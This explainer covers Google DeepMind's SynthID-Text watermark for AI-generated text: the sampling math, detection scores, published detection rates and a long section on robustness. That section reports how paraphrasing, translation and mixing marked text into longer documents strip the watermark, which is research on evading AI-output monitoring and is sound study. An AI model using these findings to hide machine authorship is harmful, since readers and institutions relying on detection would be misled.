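# SynthID-Text: Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated text

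## Marking AI-written text before October 2024

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's method for watermarking text from a language model. It leaves a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and anyone with a secret key can later test a text for it. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues reported that the watermark does not reduce text quality and is easier to detect than earlier ones. Outside researchers have since disputed the comparison with rival watermarks and how much of the pattern remains after the text is rewritten or translated.

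### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical model has a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. Some settings then adjust these probabilities. For example, a low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely. The result is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it at random, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt usually gives a different answer each time.

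How random the draw really is depends on the prompt. Take two prompts from Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024): "What's your favorite fruit?" and "What is the capital of France?" Suppose that a model gives apple, mango, peach and cherry a probability of 0.25 each in reply to the fruit question, and gives "Paris" 0.99 in reply to the other, with the last 0.01 on a single wrong answer. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

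$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

The fruit question has 2 bits of entropy and the capital question has about 0.08. A watermark that works by influencing the random choice of words therefore has many opportunities to affect the choice among four equally good fruits, but almost no opportunity when the answer is "Paris".

Entropy also varies between models. Dathathri and colleagues note that it tends to be lower in larger or more advanced models, whose next-token predictions are more certain, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) can also reduce it. This tends to make the best models harder to watermark.

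### Records, detectors and watermarks

Dathathri and colleagues compare three ways to detect AI-written text. The most direct is to keep a record of everything the model writes and look up suspicious texts in it. That takes large-scale storage and coordination, but the main problem is privacy. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, asked in his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* how a company could answer such queries without revealing what other people had used the model for. Storing only hashes of whole answers, as websites do with passwords, doesn't help much, because the hash won't match if someone copies only one paragraph or changes a few words. A record also can't separate text that only the model would have written from text that anyone would have written, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

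A post hoc detector is software that guesses from style or statistics whether a machine wrote a text. It needs no record and no cooperation from the model's owner, but it is unreliable. Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors perform poorly on text unlike their training data and are more likely to wrongly flag writing by some groups, including non-native speakers. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing "its low rate of accuracy". In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Aaronson argued that a fixed detector should get worse as language models improve, because the models are designed to predict what a human would write.

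Watermarking avoids guesswork by adding a detectable signal to the text in advance. Older methods swapped synonyms or inserted unusual Unicode characters into finished text, which could leave visible traces. SynthID-Text is a generative watermark, a newer type that software applies as it samples each token. The main limitation of generative watermarks is that whoever runs the model has to apply them. They can't help identify text from a company that doesn't take part, and they are hard to impose on people who run open models on their own machines. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark.

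### Seed, sampling rule and score

Generative watermarks look very different but share a basic structure. Dathathri and colleagues divide it into three components, following *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of watermarking schemes.

At every step, a hash function turns the secret watermarking key and the last few tokens into a number called the seed. The seed looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and tokens always produce the same seed. The sampling rule then uses this seed in choosing the next token, so the choice is correlated with the seed. To test a text, someone recomputes each seed from the text and the key, scores how closely the tokens that follow match the seeds, and compares the total with a threshold to judge whether the match is better than chance would allow. The test takes little compute because it doesn't need the prompt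 or the model.

Using more preceding tokens in the seed makes the pattern harder to notice, because long runs of tokens rarely repeat, but one changed word then spoils the seeds for several tokens after it. Dathathri and colleagues use four preceding tokens.

Anthropic, which adopted a version of SynthID-Text in 2026, compares watermarking to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays no differently, but someone who knows pi and sees the full list of moves afterwards can work out where they came from.

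### Gumbel sampling

Aaronson's proposal of 2022 fits the analogy almost exactly, because it changes only the source of the randomness. From the seed, the software computes a pseudorandom number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token $i$. If the model gives that token probability $p_i$, the rule is to choose the token with the largest value of

$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

Suppose that "apple" has probability 0.6 and $r = 0.5$, while "mango" has probability 0.4 and $r = 0.9$. Apple gets $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and mango gets $0.9^{1/0.4} \approx 0.77$, so the software writes "mango". An improbable token needs an $r$ extremely close to 1 to have much chance of being chosen. At probability 0.01, an $r$ of 0.9 yields only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

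Averaged over seeds, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The chance that token $j$'s value falls below a number $x$ between 0 and 1 is $x^{p_j}$. Token $i$ wins with the value $x$ if its own value is $x$, which has density $p_i x^{p_i - 1}$, and all the others fall below $x$, which has probability $x^{1-p_i}$ because their tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p_i$. The product of these two terms is $p_i$, and integrating it over $x$ from 0 to 1 gives $p_i$ again. The rule's name comes from an equivalent form, described by Lattimore (2026) in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, that adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

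Schemes with this property are non-distortionary, meaning that they leave the model's output probabilities unchanged on average over the seeds. For any one seed, however, the rule is deterministic, so the same prompt and key produce the same answer every time, which users would notice when they press "regenerate". In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) prove that if distortion is limited only on average, the most detectable scheme is always deterministic in this way. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness so that answers would vary, although this weakens the watermark.

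To test a text, Aaronson adds up $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$ over its tokens, using the $r$ of each token that actually appears. In human text, $r is uniformly random, so each term averages 1. In marked text, $r$ tends to be higher. With the four equally likely fruits, the one with the largest $r$ is chosen, and its term averages about 2.08. For "Paris", which is chosen with almost any $r$, the average stays close to 1. More generally, Lattimore states that distortion-free watermarking is impossible without entropy.

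Entropy therefore sets how long a text has to be. Aaronson proved that with an average entropy of $\bar H$ per token and an allowed error probability of $\delta$, a text of length proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\bar H^2}$$

is enough. Halving the entropy quadruples the bound, while extra confidence comes cheap. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal. A better score can bring the requirement down without any change to the sampling rule. Lattimore, who works at Google DeepMind, proved this for a new test: where each step is a choice between two tokens and the less likely one has a small probability $\beta$, the necessary length grows roughly as $1/\beta$ instead of $1/\beta^2$.

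### The red-green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder method. In its simplest version, a seed made from only the preceding token splits the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and the software never writes a red token. A human writer who doesn't know the lists uses a red token about half the time. The chance of avoiding red for $T$ tokens in a row is $1/2^T$, so even a tweet is long enough to reveal the watermark. The drawback is that the software can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is on the red list.

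Their practical version is softer. A share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, and the software adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. A logit is the raw number the model computes for a token before converting its results to probabilities. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to Aaronson's error probability.) The addition multiplies each green token's weight by $e^\delta$, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With $\delta = 2$ the factor is about 7.4. If two of the four fruits are green, each of those rises from 25% to about 44%, and each red one drops to about 6%. If "Paris" is red and starts at 99%, and half of the remaining 1% belongs to green tokens, it falls to about 96%. That loss is small but not quite negligible for a factual question, and it shows why this scheme counts as distortionary.

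Detection is a matter of counting. If a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which says how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would produce. In one of their examples, a passage of 36 tokens should have contained 9 green ones and had 28. The probability of that by luck is around $6 \times 10^{-14}$. In a larger trial with 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the test caught 98.4% at a threshold of $z = 4$. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, typically ones where the model was reciting something from its training data. Repetition can cause the opposite error, since a human text that keeps repeating "Barack Obama" collects a green token each time if "Obama" happens to be green there. The remedy is to count each repeated phrase only once.

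The distortion may matter less in practice than the mathematics suggests. Piet and colleagues found that red-green lists could mark the output of Llama 2 7B-chat, an open model from Meta, with no perceivable loss of quality on ordinary prose. At low temperatures, the red-green list outperformed the other schemes they tried, including Aaronson's, and needed a median of 60 tokens for detection. The settings that worked best for prose did lower the quality of computer code. They concluded that a watermark may not need to be provably invisible to be good.

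SynthID-Text keeps the same kind of seed but replaces the sampling rule with a knockout contest between candidate tokens, called tournament sampling. Dathathri and colleagues compared it with Gumbel sampling and the soft red-green list. *Simple Probability Truncation Improves Soft Red List Watermarks* (Da Silva Gameiro and Kucharavy, 2026) reports that a modified red-green list, which filters out some tokens before boosting the green ones, detects more watermarked text than SynthID at a low rate of false alarms in a test on disinformation.

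### Counting the errors

Comparisons like these use two rates. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 watermarked texts, its true-positive rate is 90%. If it also flags 10 of 1,000 human-written texts, its false-positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text, raises both rates, so neither means much alone. Dathathri and colleagues fix the false-positive rate at 1% by setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of human-written texts exceed, and then count how many watermarked texts exceed it.

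OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector, later withdrawn, with a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%. On 1,000 AI texts and 1,000 human ones, it would correctly flag 260 and wrongly flag 90. Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones when few texts are watermarked. If only 10 essays in 1,000 carry a watermark, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 9 of them and about 10 unwatermarked ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of $z = 4$ is far stricter, with a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

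### SynthID before the *Nature* paper

The name SynthID is older than the text watermark. Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, announced it on August 29, 2023 as a beta tool for a limited number of Google Cloud customers who used Imagen, Google's image generator. It hid a mark in the pixels using two neural networks trained together, one to insert the mark and one to find it. The text watermark has the same purpose but a largely different method, based on seeds and sampling rules. Gowal and Kohli mentioned text only as something the tool might later cover, along with audio and video.

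On May 14, 2024, Google DeepMind extended SynthID to text in the Gemini app and website, and to video from its Veo model. The announcement described the text method only loosely, as an adjustment to the probability scores of tokens, and gave no error rates. Google DeepMind said the watermark would work best on long and varied answers, such as essays or theatre scripts, and less well on answers to factual questions or requests to recite a Wordsworth poem. It also said the watermark was not a "silver bullet", and promised a detailed research paper and open code that summer. The paper came out on October 23.

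## The October 2024 Nature paper: the method and Google's measurements

Dathathri and colleagues designed SynthID-Text for a commercial chatbot with millions of users, where even a little extra computing per answer matters. Their co-author Pushmeet Kohli told the news site Axios, in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), that a watermark should be accurate, not change the text's meaning or quality, and run at a large scale without much extra computing.

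### Tournament sampling

At each step, the software hashes the watermarking key and the last four tokens into a seed. From the seed it computes a g-value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, for every token in the vocabulary. It does this separately for each of $m$ tournament layers, so a token that scores 1 in the first layer may well score 0 in the second.

The software then draws $2^m$ candidates from the next-token distribution, so likely tokens appear many times. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher first-layer g-value, choosing at random if the values are equal. It then pairs the remaining candidates and compares their second-layer g-values, continuing through the layers until one candidate is left, which it writes. With three layers, for example, eight candidates are reduced to four, then two, then one.

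The default is 30 layers, which would mean drawing $2^{30}$ candidates, about 1.07 billion, for every token. Production code avoids this by computing the winner's probabilities directly. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, write out the calculation for g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For g-values of 0 or 1 it becomes

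$$p'(x) = p(x)\,\bigl(1 + g(x) - S\bigr)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ before the layer, $p'(x)$ is its probability afterwards, $g(x)$ is its g-value, and $S$ is the total probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. The software applies this formula once per layer, each time to the previous layer's result, and then draws a single token. With 30 layers, this takes 30 passes over the vocabulary instead of about a billion draws.

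A layer therefore works a little like a red-green list, with the tokens that score 1 as the green ones. But the size of the boost varies. If the plausible tokens all score 1, or all score 0, the formula leaves every probability unchanged.

### One layer in numbers

Raschka (2026) illustrates the method in a set of slides with the prompt "The weather today is cold and", where the model might continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose that these are the only two options, and that the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. There are four equally likely ways to assign the g-values:

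| g-value of "grey" | g-value of "overcast" | Chance that "grey" wins | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

If only "grey" scores 1, it loses only when both candidates in the match are "overcast", so it wins with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If only "overcast" scores 1, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", which has probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If both words score 0 or both score 1, the probability of "grey" stays at 0.4. The average of the four cases is 0.4, the model's own probability for "grey", so the layer is non-distortionary.

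The watermark shows up in the g-value of the chosen token. In text written without the key, that g-value is 1 half the time. In watermarked text, it depends on $C$, the chance that two draws from the distribution give the same token. Here $C = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. When the two candidates are the same token, the match has no effect and the winner's g-value averages 1/2. When they differ, the winner scores 0 only if both do, so the average is 3/4. Putting the cases together gives

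$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{3(1-C)}{4} = \frac{3-C}{4}$$

which is 0.62 in this example. The four equally good fruits of the earlier example have $C = 0.25$ and give 0.69. "Paris", at 99%, gives about 0.505, which is nearly indistinguishable from no watermark.

### Why later layers add less

The second layer starts from the distribution the first layer produced. Half the time, "overcast" still has probability 0.6 and the other token 0.4. Otherwise the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, or 0.84 and 0.16, both more lopsided than the original. On average $C$ rises from 0.52 to about 0.578, and the expected g-value in the second layer falls to about 0.606. After enough layers, nearly all the probability is on one token, so two draws almost always match and another layer adds only random zeros and ones.

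Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Haste, Less Speed* that distortion-free watermarks in general have this problem: on average, a layer can't increase the entropy available to the next one. To address this, they weaken each layer by mixing 80% of the watermarked distribution with 20% of the distribution before that layer. In tests with 30 layers on 250-token texts, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this raised detection from 88.4% to 90.5% on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and from 83.2% to 87.4% on Mistral 7B. Each layer of the original tournament apparently uses more entropy than is best for overall detection.

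### The mean score

To test a text, the detector recomputes the g-values of its tokens from the key. The simplest statistic is the mean score, the average over all $T$ tokens and $m$ layers:

$$\text{mean score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_{t,\ell}$$

Unwatermarked text should score about 0.5. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, derive how far above 0.5 the threshold has to be. A single g-value has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of $mT$ independent ones has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{mT}$. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean:

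$$0.5 + \frac{2.326}{2\sqrt{mT}}$$

With 30 layers, this is about 0.515 for a text of 200 tokens and 0.530 for one of 50. The formula is approximate and works best for texts of at least moderate length. It also assumes the g-values are independent, which is not true if a text keeps repeating the same phrases.

The pattern is faint. In one of Omidi and colleagues' experiments, watermarked texts that the detector had already identified had an average g-value of 0.548. For a text of 100 tokens, that would mean about 1,640 ones among 3,000 g-values, compared with about 1,500 expected by chance. No reader could notice the difference, but it is more than five standard deviations.

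Because the mean score weights all layers equally, the almost random late layers dilute the early ones. Omidi and colleagues prove that detection by mean score first rises and then falls as layers are added. They also tested this on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's small open models, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 4% with one layer to 88% with 28. They report that it then fell steadily, to 1% at 100 layers. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with their own formula. Even if the additional 72 layers added only noise, a rough calculation suggests that about 30% of the texts should still be detectable. But Chen and colleagues also measured a decline on Mistral 7B, where detection was slightly lower with 30 layers than with 25.

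A simple correction is to give the early layers more weight. The documentation for Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), the paper's reference code, describes a weighted mean detector that does this and needs no training. He et al. report that weighting makes little difference, especially at high temperatures. They had more success with eight standard statistical tests that compare the full distribution of token scores, not just the average, with what chance would produce. Part of the gain at low temperatures came from repetition in the model's output, which makes it less useful than it looks, because repetitive human writing might also trigger the tests.

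### The Bayesian score

The Bayesian score is based on how much more likely each g-value is in watermarked text than in unwatermarked text. If the detector knew $C$ for a given token and layer, a g-value of 1 would multiply the odds of a watermark by $(3-C)/2$, and a 0 would multiply them by $(1+C)/2$. In the first layer of the weather example, these factors are 1.24 and 0.76. In a late layer where $C$ has reached 0.98, they are 1.01 and 0.99, so either g-value barely changes the odds. The score therefore gives little weight to uninformative layers. Extra layers eventually stop helping, but Omidi and colleagues prove that they can't make the score worse.

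In practice the detector can't determine $C$, because it has no access to the model's probabilities. It has to estimate from a token's g-values in earlier layers whether the candidates were still different at that point. It is trained to do this on labelled examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), the launch post on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, recommends at least 10,000 examples. The detector has to be retrained for every new watermarking configuration.

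The detector's score, a number between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a text is watermarked. It assumes that watermarked texts are as common as they were in the detector's training examples. If they are rarer in practice, the score overstates the probability. A threshold set on human-written texts avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

### What "non-distortionary" covers

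The worked example shows that one layer preserves the probabilities for a single token, averaged over seeds. The same is therefore true of 30 layers with independent g-values. But the probabilities of whole answers can still change, because seeds can repeat. For example, if the same four tokens come before each day's adjective in a week's weather forecast, the seed is the same every time. If the g-values make "grey" more likely on Monday, they make it more likely all week. Averaged over keys, "grey" keeps its original probability on each day, but the forecast is more repetitive than it would be without the watermark.

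Repeated context masking prevents this. The software records which four-token contexts it has already used, and when one recurs, it draws the next token without a watermark. Assuming the hash function behaves like true randomness, the probability of any complete answer, averaged over keys, is then the same as under the unwatermarked model. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-sequence non-distortion. The drawback is that the masked tokens carry no watermark signal.

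The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Two answers produced with the same key share their g-values wherever they share a context, so they tend to use the same words. In the weather example, two independent answers from the unwatermarked model agree with probability 0.52. One layer raises this to 0.578, and 30 layers raise it above 0.9. Someone who asks for several versions of a story may therefore get less variety than the model could offer, though tournament sampling keeps some randomness, unlike Gumbel sampling. Dathathri and colleagues describe a stronger form of masking that tracks contexts across several answers, which restores some variety but leaves more text unmarked.

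The paper also includes a distortionary setting, in which more than two candidates compete in each match. With three per match, "grey" wins with probability 0.784 if it alone scores 1, 0.064 if "overcast" alone does, and 0.4 in a tie. Its average probability of winning is 0.412 instead of 0.4, so the watermark slightly changes how often the model uses each word. In exchange, the expected g-value of the chosen token rises from 0.62 to 0.68. The journal's press summary on Nature Asia describes this as a small sacrifice in quality for a better watermark.

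### Testing quality on Gemini users

Google tested the watermark's effect on quality in a live experiment in Gemini. The system sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of the model, and the researchers compared users' feedback on about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

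This test measured perceived quality, not detection, so it yielded no true-positive rate for Gemini. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 million responses were rated, and only rated responses provide evidence of users' opinions. Random assignment and the size of the test still make it good evidence that the watermark did no obvious damage, but it is weaker evidence about subtle effects. A user sees one answer and can't compare it with what the unwatermarked model would have written, and no single rating can reveal that answers to different people have become more alike.

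In a separate study, human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference. Both findings are expected mathematically for a non-distortionary watermark, so they mainly confirm that the software works as the theory assumes.

### Detection rates

Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on small open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. The natural comparison for SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting is Gumbel sampling, which is also non-distortionary. Omidi and colleagues read the paper's chart for Gemma 7B as showing that, at 400 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text had a true-positive rate of 85% and Gumbel sampling 73%. They say the test used the Bayesian score with 30 layers on 1,500 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple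 explanations.

The improvement is substantial, but a detector with an 85% detection rate still misses about one in seven watermarked texts of roughly 300 English words. Short texts are much harder to detect, and Omidi and colleagues give the paper's best detection rate at 50 tokens as around 30%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Google DeepMind's statement that the technique can be applied to as few as three sentences. That may be true of adding the watermark, but a detector held to a 1% false positive rate would miss most passages that short.

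Outside researchers have measured higher detection rates on unedited text. With 30 layers and a much stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, Chen and colleagues detected 93.8% of 250-token texts from Llama 3.2 3B and 91.9% of those from Mistral 7B. At 150 tokens, the rates were 75.1% and 73.1%. Their prompts came from C4, a large collection of web pages. Omidi and colleagues' 88% on Gemma 7B, at only 100 tokens, is also hard to compare with the original paper's 85% at 400 tokens. Different prompts and temperatures probably explain much of the gap, since both affect entropy, so a detection rate for SynthID-Text is hard to interpret without those settings.

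The models tested were small even in 2024, which further limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the numbers. Dathathri and colleagues expect entropy to be lower in more advanced models. Detection could therefore need longer texts on the systems people use in late 2026, unless developers choose settings that leave more randomness.

### Speed and languages

Tournament sampling increased the time needed to generate text by 0.57% in the paper's test. The increase is small because the language model does the same work as before and only the last step changes. Many commercial systems use speculative sampling, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues adapted the watermark to this technique in two ways. One keeps the watermark fully detectable but can slow the system down, while the other maintains speed but can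 make the watermark harder to detect.

The Decoder also reports that the method works well across languages. The method isn't specific to English, because the seeds and g-values depend only on tokens and the key. Detection can still vary between languages if the model's next token is more predictable in some than in others. The result concerns text the model originally wrote in each language. Translating a finished text replaces its tokens, which changes most of the g-values the detector relies on.

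## How well the watermark survives editing, paraphrase and translation

In its May 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind said the watermark performs well when someone crops a text, changes a few words or paraphrases it mildly. It also said that confidence scores can fall greatly after thorough rewriting or translation, and that the tool isn't built to stop motivated adversaries such as hackers. Google acknowledged the same limits when it released the tool to developers, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI tool lets developers watermark and detect text*.

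In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) cite section C.6 of the *Nature* paper's supplement, where paraphrasing reduced the AUC to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens. The AUC is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers object that Google's test didn't check the quality of the paraphrases. The AUC also averages over all possible thresholds, including ones with far too many false positives for practical use.

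### How one edit spreads

Each seed depends on the four preceding tokens, so changing a token affects more than its own score. Take ten tokens from the middle of a longer text, treating each word as one token, and replace "cold" with "chilly":

| Original | Edited | g-values |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | same |
| weather | weather | same |
| today | today | same |
| is | is | same |
| cold | chilly | new |
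| and | and | new |
| grey | grey | new |
| with | with | new |
| light | light | new |
| rain | rain | same |

The new g-values are random, so changing one word erased the signal at five positions. "Rain" keeps its g-values because the four tokens before it are unchanged.

Cropping does much less damage. It spoils at most four scores, at the start of the excerpt, and otherwise weakens the test only by shortening the text. Replacing 20 tokens in a row spoils 24 scores, while 20 changes spread far apart spoil 100. If the changes fall at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens, a score survives only when its own token and the four before it are all unchanged, which has probability

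$$(1-\varepsilon)^5$$

With 10% of tokens changed, 59% of the scores survive. With 20% changed, 33% survive, and with half changed, only 3%.

The watermark can survive somewhat heavier editing in longer texts. If a 200-token text has a mean score of 0.548, the average Omidi and colleagues found in texts their detector had caught, changing about one token in five would lower the score to the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. At 1,000 tokens, it would take about one in three, and most thorough paraphrases change more than that.

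One experiment seems to contradict this arithmetic. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tested synonym substitution on 200-token texts from Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model. At a replacement ratio of 70%, the detector caught 82% of watermarked texts, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. If 70% of the tokens had really changed, about 0.2% of the scores would have survived and detection would have been hopeless. Many tokens probably didn't change, because the software replaced each hidden word with the top guess of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and that guess is often the original word. The result supports Google's claim that the watermark survives changes to a few words, but probably doesn't show that it survives changes to most of them.

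### Paraphrase

Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a much harder test. They used DIPPER, an off-the-shelf paraphrasing model, to rewrite watermarked texts from Llama 2 7B that averaged 1,000 tokens. They counted an attempt as a success only if the paraphrase was good and the detector missed it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More than 90% of attempts succeeded, compared with only 2% and 26% when they used DIPPER against two red-green watermarks.

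In a small initial test for *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated five texts with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They then had GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, write a paraphrase and a summary of each. The detector flagged four of the five originals and none of the ten rewrites.

Their later, more informative test used 500 watermarked texts of up to 200 tokens, with a threshold set for a false-positive rate of about 1%. Paraphrasing with DIPPER reduced the detection rate from 86.6% to 6.4%. Summarizing reduced it to 32.9%, but the detector also flagged 27.5% of the summaries of unwatermarked texts, so the watermark accounts for few of those detections. False positives were so common because they had set the threshold, 0.515, on full-length texts, and the scores of short texts vary more around 0.5 by chance. With only 15 scored tokens, about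 26% of unwatermarked texts would score above the threshold.

A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also paraphrased 250 of the watermarked texts, with instructions to keep the order, information and length. The detector caught 6.8% of the paraphrases, compared with 82% of the same texts before paraphrasing. It caught a similar share, 4.8%, when the second model added its own red-green watermark.

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses SynthID-Text as a baseline for a rival watermark. On paraphrased texts from OPT-1.3B, SynthID-Text had a true-positive rate of about 20% at a 5% false-positive rate, for both news and book summaries. The ordinary red-green list watermark reached 91.5% for news and 90% for book summaries.

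Han and colleagues also used DIPPER, and their results look far better for SynthID-Text. The detector caught 89.5% of the paraphrases in their hardest setting, but it also wrongly flagged 23% of unwatermarked texts. The false-positive rate was this high because they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms, instead of fixing the false-positive rate. They also ran DIPPER very gently, with its vocabulary setting at 10 and its reordering setting at 5, both out of 100.

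| Test | Watermarked model | Paraphraser | False-positive rate | Detected after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, about 1,000 tokens | DIPPER | 0.1% | under 10% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, up to 200 tokens | DIPPER | about 1% | 6.4% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, up to 200 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | about 1% | 6.8% |
| Li and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | not comparable in strength | 5% | about 20% |
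| Han and colleagues | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 200 tokens | DIPPER, mild settings | 23% | 89.5% |

The false-positive rate and the strength of the paraphrase probably explain most of the spread in results. The detector also matters. Jovanović and colleagues used the weighted mean score and Nemecek and colleagues the plain mean, while Google also offers a trained Bayesian score. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a competing watermark, reports that a Bayesian detector degraded sharply on text unlike its training examples. A different detector could change these figures somewhat, but no detector can recover scores that the paraphrase has replaced with random ones. In all the tests with low false-positive rates, an ordinary paraphrase removed most of the detectable signal.

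### Watermarked passages in longer documents

Pasting a watermarked passage into a human-written document leaves the passage's tokens intact but brings the average g-value closer to chance. The passage adds the same excess to the total g-value however long the document is, while the random variation in that total grows with the square root of the document's length. A passage that scores 6 standard deviations above chance on its own therefore scores about 1.9 in a document ten times as long, below the threshold of 2.326 for a 1% false-positive rate.

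Han and colleagues surrounded 200 watermarked tokens with ten times as much human text, and the AUC fell to 0.62. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the detector caught 99.5% of the mixed documents but also flagged 53% of the unwatermarked ones. The F1 score was 0.788, or 0.821 in a second run in the same paper. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags everything would get 0.667 on their evenly balanced sample.

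Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text and found that whole-document tests lost significance at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. They instead search the document for the passages that look most watermarked and apply a penalty for the number of passages examined. With their own watermark, this search still worked in a 12,000-token document. It failed when they split the 400 tokens into five pieces in an 8,000-token document, because each piece, at about 80 tokens, was too short to overcome the penalty.

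A similar search should be possible for SynthID-Text with the mean or weighted mean score, because the distribution of those scores in unwatermarked text is known. The Bayesian score is harder to use this way because it isn't the probability of a false alarm, so it can't easily be corrected for thousands of comparisons.

### Translation

Translation can mean three different things here, and the watermark behaves differently in each.

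If an unwatermarked system translates a watermarked English answer into Chinese, little of the original text survives except an occasional name or number, and the score should fall to about 0.5. Someone who suspects that a text was translated could translate it back into English before testing it, but this would recover only fragments of the original wording.

Han and colleagues tested that round trip, known as back-translation, with a small open translation model. The results below again use the threshold that gave the best F1 score.

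| Language in between | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 67.5% | 15.5% | 0.738 |
| Italian | 76% | 11% | 0.813 |
| Chinese | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.711 |
| Japanese | 71.5% | 3% | 0.819 |

Some signal survives because a round trip often restores short phrases exactly, and any run of five original tokens keeps one score. Japanese preserved the most signal, although Han and colleagues first suggest that languages closer to English should preserve more. They later argue that the quality of the translator matters more than the language. For their own modified watermark, the true-positive rate after a trip through Chinese was 68% with the small model and 92% with Google Translate. A better translator presumably returns wording closer to the original, which would make back-translation with good modern systems less damaging than the table suggests. However,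 they didn't report the same comparison for SynthID-Text itself.

When a watermarked model answers directly in Chinese, the watermark is present as usual.

When a watermarked model translates something a person wrote, the translation can test positive even though the ideas and arguments are entirely human, because the model chooses the words. The signal will usually be weaker than in an essay the model writes itself, because the source text leaves it fewer choices. A paraphrase experiment by Nemecek and colleagues offers a rough comparison. When the second model applied a red-green watermark while closely paraphrasing an unwatermarked text, the red-green detector found it 39.2% of the time at about 1% false positives. A positive result on a translated essay would correctly indicate that a model chose the wording, but a teacher could wrongly conclude that the model also wrote the original.

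### Spoofing

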